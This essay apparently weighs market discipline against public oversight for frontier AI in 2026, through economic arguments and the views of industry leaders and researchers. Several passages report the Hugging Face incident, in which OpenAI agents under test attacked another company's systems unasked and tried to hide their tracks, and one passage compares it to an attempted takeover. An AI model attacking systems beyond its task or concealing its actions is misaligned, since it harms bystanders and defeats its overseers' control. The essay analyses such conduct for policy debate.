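# Frontier AI as a product left to the market or a technology under public oversight

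## What the dispute over frontier AI and markets is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build these models and sell access to them, and people disagree about what keeps those companies careful. One view is that frontier AI resembles other goods, in that customers leave for a competitor when a product goes wrong and courts make the maker pay for the damage. The other view is that the worst damage would fall on people who never bought the product, so a public body has to supervise how companies develop the technology. The heads of two of these companies disagreed over this in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company already had enough reason to be careful.

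### Frontier models, their makers and their customers

An AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from examples (text, images, computer code) instead of following rules written by a programmer. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. "Frontier" models are the most advanced of these, and which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. OpenAI's was GPT-5.5. By September, the company had given some users its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

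Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most advanced", and they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. At least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, as Sexton notes, and projections put 239 models above the higher threshold by 2030. Most of those will presumably be far from the frontier by then.

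Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Developers, the companies that train frontier models, earn this money back in several ways. Individuals pay a subscription for a chatbot. Other companies pay to connect their own software to the model, at a price based on how much text or other data it processes. Customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, and subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*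 (2026). Developers also sell agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists a coding agent and an agent for office work among the company's products. The Business Times' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* reported that OpenAI decided in January 2026 to add advertising.

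The frontier AI business is growing very fast. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion in October. With this much money at stake, a developer has a great deal to lose from a scandal or a delay.

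Many people who use a frontier model never deal with its developer. For example, an airline might build a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI. OpenAI is then the developer, and the airline is the deployer, the company that builds a service on someone else's model. A passenger who gets a wrong answer about a refund has a contract only with the airline, and may not know whose model gave the answer. (A company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.) The split matters for blame because the airline can fix a fault in its own instructions, but a fault in the model may turn up in every other service built on it, including those in hospitals and banks, and no single deployer is well placed to find it.

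### Costs that fall on outsiders

Suppose a factory burns cheap coal, and the smoke costs its neighbours $3,000 a month in laundry and doctors' bills. Clean coal would cost the factory $1,000 a month more, so switching would leave everyone taken together $2,000 a month better off. But the owner does not pay the neighbours' bills, and so buys the cheap coal. The factory's customers will not correct this either, because dirty coal makes their goods cheaper.

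Economists call the neighbours' loss an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a transaction. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou developed the idea more than a century ago, and a September 2026 commentary in The National applied it to frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim neither bought nor sold the system, and its price does not reflect the harm to the victim.

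Harm from an AI model is harder to trace to a responsible party than smoke from a chimney. According to the commentary in The National, developers cannot always explain why a capability emerged in a model or predict every way the model might behave, which makes it harder to settle whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay.

Externalities can also be benefits. If researchers use a frontier model to find a cure, patients who never paid the developer gain from it, and a rule that holds back the model may hold back the cure. Effects on outsiders therefore do not by themselves settle the case for regulation. But they make the price a customer will pay a poor guide to what a model is worth to everyone, since that price may be too high or too low.

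### Frequent small harms and rare enormous ones

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

A flaw that costs each of a million customers $100 a year costs $100 million a year in total. Another flaw might harm nobody in most years but have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected cost, the probability multiplied by the loss, is also $100 million a year. Such a disaster is a tail risk, meaning a very large harm with a low probability.

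The two flaws are equally bad on paper, but people learn about them differently. The developer hears about the $100 flaw from angry customers within days and can watch the complaints fall as engineers repair it. It gets no such feedback about the other flaw. If five developers each carry that flaw for ten years, the chance of no disaster is about 99.5%. If the true risk were ten times larger, 1 in 1,000 a year, it would still be about 95%. Customers and insurers can therefore learn very little from a decade without a disaster about which risk they face, and a careful developer looks much the same to them as a careless one.

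These numbers are invented, and there are no agreed figures for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence for some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media. They say the evidence for risks that may come with more capable models consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Much of the dispute is about how far to trust that kind of evidence.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

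A society can deal with dangerous products before or after they cause harm. Beforehand, it can set rules for how they are built, require tests, or require a licence to sell them. Afterwards, victims can sue the maker for damages, customers can switch to competitors, and investors can sell their shares. Most countries use both approaches for medicines. A drug has to pass tests before a company may sell it, and patients can still sue if it injures them.

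Making companies pay for harm after it happens has advantages. A court can examine actual harm rather than predict it, and each company can choose its own precautions, which it probably understands better than an official would. But the threat of having to pay works only if someone can trace the harm to the company. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users, and because outsiders see little of how developers manage risk. The threat may still make a company more careful to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, but a lawsuit could not undo the disaster if it happened anyway.

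*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the tools for acting earlier. Regulators license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. In a few fields they step in before there is anything to sell. In the United States, for example, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. A middle course is to fine a company for breaking a safety rule, which happens after the breach but may come well before any harm.

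Regulators who act early have to guess which rules will work. Anderljung and colleagues worry that heavy rules would hamper innovation, including research on safety itself, and strengthen the companies that already lead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A major law usually takes years, during which models keep improving from month to month.

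### The two positions

People who see frontier AI as a product think it needs roughly what other goods need, namely competition, consumer choice and liability. A developer whose model leaks a client's data or wrecks a client's files will lose the client and may lose a lawsuit. Investors and insurers watch for the same failures, and together these pressures make up market discipline. Supporters of this view also argue that the people who build the models know them best and that every month of delay keeps useful tools from someone, so they see outside control of development as a burden with doubtful benefits. Mark Zuckerberg argues that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, similarly says that a company should pause if it finds its product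 unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Proponents of the technology framing argue that looking only at sales and individual uses misses much of what frontier AI does, because its effects spread across a whole society. Customers have much less reason to abandon a model that serves them well but endangers strangers than one that fails them. A developer that holds back a model for more tests may also lose business to one that does not. Proponents therefore call for public oversight, which means binding supervision of developers by a public body or by private bodies it authorises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and asks for slower development monitored by outside evaluators.

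Zuckerberg and Amodei both rely partly on markets and partly on government. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg counts "significant liability" among the things that keep developers careful. Liability exists only because legislatures and courts create it. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety. They disagree about whether market discipline is enough for the largest risks and, if it isn't, what a government should add.

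### How the question arose

The argument took its present shape in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

Anderljung and colleagues published their paper the same year. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They did not think the models then on sale had reached that point. The term is now used more loosely, and a model doesn't have to be dangerous to be called a frontier model.

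They gave three reasons why ordinary software rules would be inadequate. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, sometimes only after its release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, since users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to LLaMa in early 2023, users had posted the model's underlying files on several websites, against Meta's terms. Rules that apply only where a model is used, such as in a hospital or a power station, would therefore come too late to prevent some of the danger. They concluded that self-regulation was a useful start but probably not enough, and that governments should set safety standards, obtain information from developers and enforce compliance. They were cautious about licences, which they thought might be excessive for the models of 2023.

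The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and later in Seoul and Paris, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of stronger models. By May 2026, as Sexton records, the European Union, California and New York had binding rules for frontier developers, but the US federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models.

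In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In the Hugging Face incident the next month, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within days, The Indian Express reported, while the investor David Sacks questioned his motives. Zuckerberg replied on 15 September.

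Some supporters of public oversight were not pleased that Amodei was leading the call for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

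## Products and general-purpose technologies

Zuckerberg's case for leaving developers alone depends on customers who notice when an AI agent fails them. That works well for many goods. Someone who buys a kettle knows within a week whether it leaks, and a company that makes leaky kettles runs out of buyers. A product, in this economic sense, is something a company sells to a buyer who wants it for some use and can judge how well it does the job. (Courts have their own definition, which affects what an injured person can sue for.)

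Buyers can judge some products much better than others. A patient who takes a pill to prevent strokes and never has one can't tell whether the pill worked. Even a buyer with perfect judgment has little reason to ask about harm to outsiders, such as the neighbours of a coal-burning factory. Calling frontier AI a product is therefore a claim about which faults customers will catch, not about how much damage the other faults could do.

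### Technologies that spread through the economy

A general-purpose technology is something much wider. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity illustrates the third. Early factories ran every machine from one steam engine, through shafts and belts along the ceiling, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Once each machine had its own electric motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Much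 of the motor's value to industry came from this layout, which the motor's inventors did not devise.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worried that economies would develop such technologies too slowly. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five industries, or $20 million in all. If the maker can charge only 40% of what the motor is worth to its users, it collects $8 million and drops the project, and the maker and users together miss a net gain of $10 million. The users have a similar problem. A textile company that rebuilds its mill around motors creates demand for better ones, and part of the profit from that demand goes to the motor maker. Printers and bakers then get better motors too, without having paid for the mill, so each industry has some reason to wait for the others to invest first.

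The usual remedies are research grants and large early orders, like those the US military and space programme placed for the first microchips. This reasoning does not support safety rules, and it implies that a rule that delayed the technology would hold back every industry that uses it. Someone who wants public oversight of frontier AI has to show separately that the technology could seriously harm outsiders. The three criteria do suggest that harm could spread by the same routes as the benefits, since one flawed model can underlie the software of hundreds of companies, and criminals also invent new uses for a technology.

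### Six test cases

Something can be sold as a product and also be part of a general-purpose technology, a family of inventions that changes an economy over decades. Households buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour, for example, and electricity also changed how factories were organised. The table applies both terms to six cases.

| Case | Can a buyer judge it? | General-purpose technology? |
|---|---|---|
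| Electricity | Yes, on price and reliability | Yes |
| An aircraft | An airline can judge fuel use, but passengers cannot inspect the wings | No, it mostly serves transport |
| A drug | Patients feel side effects but often cannot tell whether it worked | No, it treats particular illnesses |
| A model sold through paid access | Yes, on the buyer's own tasks | One version of such a technology |
| A model given away free | Users can judge it, but nobody pays | One version of such a technology |
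| A model used only inside its developer | There is no outside buyer | The same technology before it has spread |

A single model could pass through all three of the AI cases. A developer might use it internally for some months, then sell access, and later publish the files for anyone to download and run, which would make it an open-weight model. The model's abilities could stay the same throughout, but who can put pressure on the developer would change. Paying customers can take their business elsewhere, whereas the developer loses no sale when someone stops using a free download. It also cannot take back the copies.

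People outside a company cannot opt out of a model it has not released. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into another company's systems, although people had assumed that a model with no users could do little damage. An essay in Breakthrough Journal stresses that every high-profile incident of this kind has involved models under test, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The essay treats this as reassuring about the products, which it probably is, but it also means that the safeguards protecting OpenAI's customers did not protect Hugging Face, a bystander.

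### Leicht's case against the product view

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that current AI systems are products but thinks it is a mistake to regulate them that way. One reason, Leicht argues, is that product rules address each harm separately, when harms and benefits can come from the same abilities. The teaching ability and general knowledge that make a model a good tutor also make it more useful to a criminal, and engineers can't easily remove one use and keep the other. Campaigners press for rules on scams, biosecurity specialists for rules on pathogens and unions for rules on jobs, but hardly anyone lobbies for the benefits that all these rules would reduce. Leicht sees the result in the EU's AI Act, under which one system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once.

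Product regulators can weigh benefits against harms. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines with severe side effects, such as chemotherapy, when the benefit is large enough. But they mostly compare benefit and harm to the same patient. A frontier model's benefits and harms can fall on different people. The same model can tutor a pupil and help someone scam a stranger, and an agency that oversees schools or banks sees only one of these uses.

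Leicht adds that liability doesn't weigh benefits against harms either, because a company can't escape a lawsuit by pointing to everyone its model has helped. A company that must pay for the harm it does can still weigh that cost against what customers pay it, but this leaves out benefits it can't charge for. Suppose a model does $10 billion of good and $3 billion of harm, and its developer can collect $2 billion from customers. The model is worth having, yet a developer that paid for all the harm would lose $1 billion by releasing it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's investment problem gives Leicht some support here, although a government could in principle cover the loss with a subsidy and keep the liability.

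Autonomous agents raise a different problem. Leicht writes that people currently blame the user who misuses a system and the developer whose system does damage when used as advertised. Neither case covers an agent that works for many people at once, or carries out a vague instruction in a way nobody foresaw. Leicht draws on the policy writer Dean Ball's objection that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, encourages care only if care can reduce the risk. If nobody can predict what agents will do, companies may stop deploying them.

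The Hugging Face incident is a poor example of this, even though nobody had asked for the attack. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the safeguards, so responsibility is easy to trace. A company can also strengthen its safeguards without predicting an agent's behaviour in detail. Leicht's argument applies better to agents from several companies that act for many users and deal with one another, because a court might never work out who was at fault for a loss. Unpredictable agents would cause problems for public inspectors too, since they also have to guess what to test for.

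Some effects come from the combined use of many products. Leicht's example is the claim that smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health. If they did, the cause was the spread of many phones and apps together, and a regulator who examined each release would have approved them all. AI companions and AI therapists could have similar effects. The evidence on phones is disputed, and Leicht makes the point only conditionally, but antibiotics are an established case, since prescriptions that are each sensible can together breed resistant bacteria. Health agencies track resistance and discourage needless prescriptions while continuing to approve antibiotics. The argument therefore supports monitoring society-wide effects and being ready to act on them. It gives much weaker support to inspecting a frontier model before release, because an inspector in 2007 could have tested the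 first iPhone for a year without finding any harm to teenagers.

Leicht makes two further points briefly. The first, that product regulation does not reach models a developer uses only internally, matters more to the dispute between Amodei and Zuckerberg than the rest of the essay. Events in July showed that this gap is real. The second is that a developer desperate to win a race might launch an unsafe product and accept the penalty, but such a developer might break any other kind of rule too.

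Leicht also worries that product rules could be too strict as well as too narrow, and fears "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young". Leicht would instead regulate what goes into AI, meaning the companies that build models and the control of data, computing power and the models themselves. Leicht favours transparency requirements, private bodies that monitor developers, and more work on controlling AI systems. In exchange, people would have to accept some scams, some lost jobs and some crimes becoming easier. This approach would be lighter than product rules on what models do and stricter on who builds them, so it does not fully match either side's position.

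### Ng's case for regulating applications

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, also calls AI a general-purpose technology, and concludes that governments should regulate its applications but leave the technology itself alone. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares AI to the electric motor. A motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Officials can work out what would make a blender or a car dangerous, but they can't judge much about a motor's dangers without knowing what it will drive. In Ng's terms, a model that is still in its developer's data centre and has no users is a technology. It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a purpose such as diagnosing disease.

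Ng used the same comparison in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that could have made developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he asks readers to imagine a law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor. Manufacturers would close or make motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines along with guided bombs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on partly similar grounds. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom did not go as far as Ng, however, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

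The idea of regulating uses and effects has some historical support. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes legislation on genetically modified crops that covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, a laboratory technique. Breeders turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got commercially useful genetic changes outside the rules. A rule that picks out AI models by the amount of computation behind them could fail in the same way. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* adds that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety but not the tracks and switches. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since Congress did regulate railway hardware to protect workers. In 1893 it required American trains to have power brakes and automatic couplers, after the old couplers had maimed thousands of workers.

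The best evidence for Ng's position concerns misuse. He cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to. A model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites are better suited to stopping the attack.

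Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also saw an advantage in models that developers keep on their own computers, because the developer, unlike a motor manufacturer, can look back over an account's requests and identify a criminal. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it. A witness before Canada's Parliament, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, objected more strongly that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model and that the model itself is the source of the most extreme risks.

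Motors also don't do anything until someone connects them to something. OpenAI's agents had been connected in one sense, since they had tools and a task, but the attack on Hugging Face was not part of any application. Ng wants stricter rules for applications with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100. That is sensible for false information, but it would mean that a model being tested internally receives the least attention.

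A model's size matters more for some harms than for others. Ng argues that the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger because a small model can give bad medical advice or spread false information just as a large one can. He is right about those harms, but breaking into well-defended computer systems takes more ability, so the strength of the model matters a good deal there.

Ng's position rests on a belief that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He showed the senators how one might estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century, using a 1-in-1,000 chance that a leading system goes rogue, a 1-in-100 chance that other AI systems fail to catch it, and a 1-in-100 chance that it obtains the means to kill everyone. The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng calls the numbers hypothetical. Breaking the scenario into steps is a good way to find out where people disagree,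 but the answer depends heavily on the guesses. If each step had a 1-in-10 chance, the total would be 1 in 1,000. His view had not softened by September 2026, when Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* reported that he counted cybersecurity among the real risks and wanted companies to treat safety as practical engineering.

### AI as a normal technology

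Narayanan and Kapoor later set out a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of applications, the decision to adopt those applications, and their spread through the economy. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, however good, still needs time to train staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan repeated the argument to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, and added that people collectively have a good deal of power over how the change turns out.

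Narayanan and Kapoor based their policy conclusion on where they thought harm arises. In a 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that benefits and risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If so, society has many chances to intervene between a new capability and a disaster, and governments can worry less about how fast developers improve their models. They also think the social effects of AI are very hard to foresee. AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage took most observers by surprise. Leicht starts from much the same observation but wants policy aimed at inputs, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and adapt to it.

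Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow adoption does little to protect anyone from attackers, who don't have to retrain staff as a hospital does. The paper responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They report his answer as no, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even developers did not expect. They reply that restrictions would gain little time, since open-weight models were at most months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps until it was licensing every release. They would rather pay experts to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic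 DNA.

These measures depend heavily on government to fund the work, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government has not been good at this. A delay of a few months could also help defenders a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the case of voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare. So resilience and a modest slowdown differ less than they first appear to.

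*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, rejects the theory's basic premises. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right aims. If AI spreads and improves as fast as the group expects, many of the later chances to intervene will disappear.

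The events of 2026 changed Narayanan and Kapoor's minds on part of this. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think their broader theory holds, because the agents caused limited harm, hid their tracks badly and provoked a fierce public reaction long before anything worse happened. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, finds the same incident far more alarming. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, though the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over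 completely.

Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call standards for how AI companies govern themselves a key way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase. For policy, this concession matters more than the disagreement about how frightened to be. It is also compatible with their own test for extraordinary government action. They wrote in May that an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring a licence for every model to stop criminals from misusing it would do at least the first two. A law on how a developer contains its own agents during tests would burden the responsible company, go through the ordinary legislative process, and follow an incident that has already occurred.

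### Why neither label settles the policy

The labels people use for AI don't always match their positions on oversight. Ng calls AI a general-purpose technology and opposes rules on models. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the physicist Max Tegmark argues for oversight in terms that sound like the product view. He asks governments to treat AI as they treat other powerful industries, by requiring companies to persuade independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms.

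Tegmark has a point about products, since governments inspect drugs and aircraft closely before anyone may sell them. The electric motor helped transform the whole economy, but no inventor needed a licence to design a better one. Rules now cover the wiring, the blender and the factory floor instead. Patients can't judge a drug for themselves and passengers can't inspect a wing, so experts do it for them. An aircraft can also crash into people on the ground, while a motor on a workbench endangers hardly anyone but the inventor.

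A frontier model that drafts letters is probably closer to the motor, because a customer can read the letter and a bad one does little harm to strangers. A model that has a route to the internet during testing is closer to the aircraft. The essay in Breakthrough Journal also compares the 2026 tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails, and presents this as a reason for calm. But test flights in the United States need a certificate, and in May 2026 there was no federal equivalent for frontier models.

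## The argument that competition makes developers careful

Whether frontier models need an equivalent of the test-flight certificate depends partly on how careful their makers would be without one. Zuckerberg and Huang argued in September 2026 that competition already makes them careful enough. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers want AI systems that are safe.
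2. Buyers can tell safer systems from more dangerous ones.
3. When a system fails, its buyers move to a rival.
4. Enough of the harm comes back to the developer, through lost sales, lawsuits or a lower share price, to make prevention worth its cost.
5. So competition rewards safety, and over time it also makes safety cheaper, because developers look for less expensive ways to provide it.

Economists who study product safety generally accept a version of this argument. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, explain that buyers who know how safe each product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it, and that its maker also loses reputation. In a well-functioning market with perfect information, companies would spend the right amount on safety without anyone telling them to. The three thought AI companies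 had the same incentives as other companies, from customers, courts and regulators, but that these were weaker in AI. Their paper predates ChatGPT and relies more on reasoning than on data, so it helps to check each premise against what has happened in other industries.

### What Zuckerberg and Huang said

Zuckerberg wrote on X on 15 September that he expects trust and alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend) to become the main things that set one company's models apart from another's. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as Chris Thomas reported for Reuters. He thinks every lab already has a reason to go only as fast as it safely can, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without asking rivals to do the same.

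Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, made the point about switching more directly, writing that if Meta's models are not aligned with people and businesses, those customers "will move to more aligned options". Business Today's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don't need to slow down* also cites Zuckerberg's earlier warning that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

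Huang spoke the same day at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, according to Stanciuc's *“We don't need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) reports that he regards safety as a problem for engineers rather than lawyers, because an AI model, though complicated, is still a computer system. He also thinks the market already gives companies reason to hold back products they doubt.

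Later that month, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reported that Huang had taken a harder line on labs that cannot contain their own experiments. His position goes beyond released products and would cover even a model with no customers. But customers can't shut down an experiment they don't know about, so Huang's rule would rely on the lab to close itself.

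As Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted, Huang has an obvious interest here because Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies grow faster. His interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make it wrong.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Buyers clearly want systems that work. At Dreamforce, Salesforce announced a model for managing customer relations and advertised that it made about a third as many errors as leading models on the same kind of work, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026). A company would be unlikely to promote that figure unless business customers cared about it. But this is only one announcement, and the figure covers mistakes in the customer's own work. It does not show that customers would pay more for a model that was less dangerous to strangers.

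Zuckerberg's wording has the same limit. He wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", meaning with their users, but a fraudster also wants an agent that follows instructions faithfully.

In cars, the two kinds of safety overlap only partly. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both the driver and pedestrians, so a driver who insists on good brakes protects both. But a heavy car protects the people inside it partly by increasing the danger to whoever it hits, and buyers who care only about their own families will choose the heavy car.

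Even buyers who care about outsiders may not act on it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, points out that one customer's purchase makes no noticeable difference to the total harm, so even people who would all prefer a cleaner market buy the cheaper goods. The economist thinks a danger that AI poses to everyone would be much harder to handle than local pollution, because it is global and people disagree about whether it exists.

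Defenders can answer that most AI faults are more like bad brakes, which endanger the buyer as well as other people. An agent that ignores its limits and breaks into a stranger's computer would also endanger its customer's network, and training that prevents one should help prevent the other. This seems right for many accidents, but the argument is weaker when the buyer wants the thing that harms outsiders. Microsoft, for example, warned in 2018 that governments could use facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech. A government that buys it for surveillance has no reason to complain when it works. Safeguards would cost the seller money without making the product more attractive to buyers, and Askell and colleagues give this as the reason Microsoft asked for regulation of a technology it sold.

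### What buyers can see

A business can count how often a model gets its invoices wrong, but it can't easily find out how likely the model is to help someone attack a power grid. Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, which customers can't check for themselves. Large AI models are probably even harder to check, because nobody can try every possible input.

The developer may not know whether its product is dangerous either. Under Huang's rule, a company should hold back a product it lacks confidence in. This works only if the company's confidence is accurate, because an overconfident company could follow the rule and still release something dangerous.

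Expert buyers do not fully solve this problem. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and disrupted thousands of flights, a case Infobae sets against Huang's optimism. The airlines that bought the software had technical staff and a strong interest in keeping their computers running, but they did not anticipate the fault, and many of the stranded passengers had probably never heard of CrowdStrike.

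The best reply is that buyers don't have to inspect anything themselves. Few drivers could run a crash test, but they can read the results. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reported that Zuckerberg called for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" and said Meta already used outside evaluators in several areas. If careful developers publish good results, customers may start to ask why others publish nothing, and this could push even reluctant companies to release their results.

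Some ratings already exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index. One set of grades covered how well companies had prepared for extreme risks from future systems, including their research on alignment and control. Anthropic had the highest grade, a D, and Meta got an F. Customers could have used these grades to punish carelessness, but even the highest-rated company had a poor grade.

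Anthropic's sales grew very fast in the following year, as Zuckerberg's theory would predict if customers had read the index, but also as one would expect if Anthropic's models were simply better at writing software. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether customers gave anything up for safety, such as by accepting a slower or more expensive model because outside tests found it less dangerous. Survey answers praising a company's trustworthiness would be weaker evidence, because customers give up nothing by offering praise.

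Outside evaluation also depends on what evaluators can examine. Amodei wants them to have extensive access to frontier systems. Zuckerberg would let each lab arrange its own evaluations, and a lab that fears a bad result could let evaluators test its chatbot's behavior but not its internal agents.

### Whether customers leave after a failure

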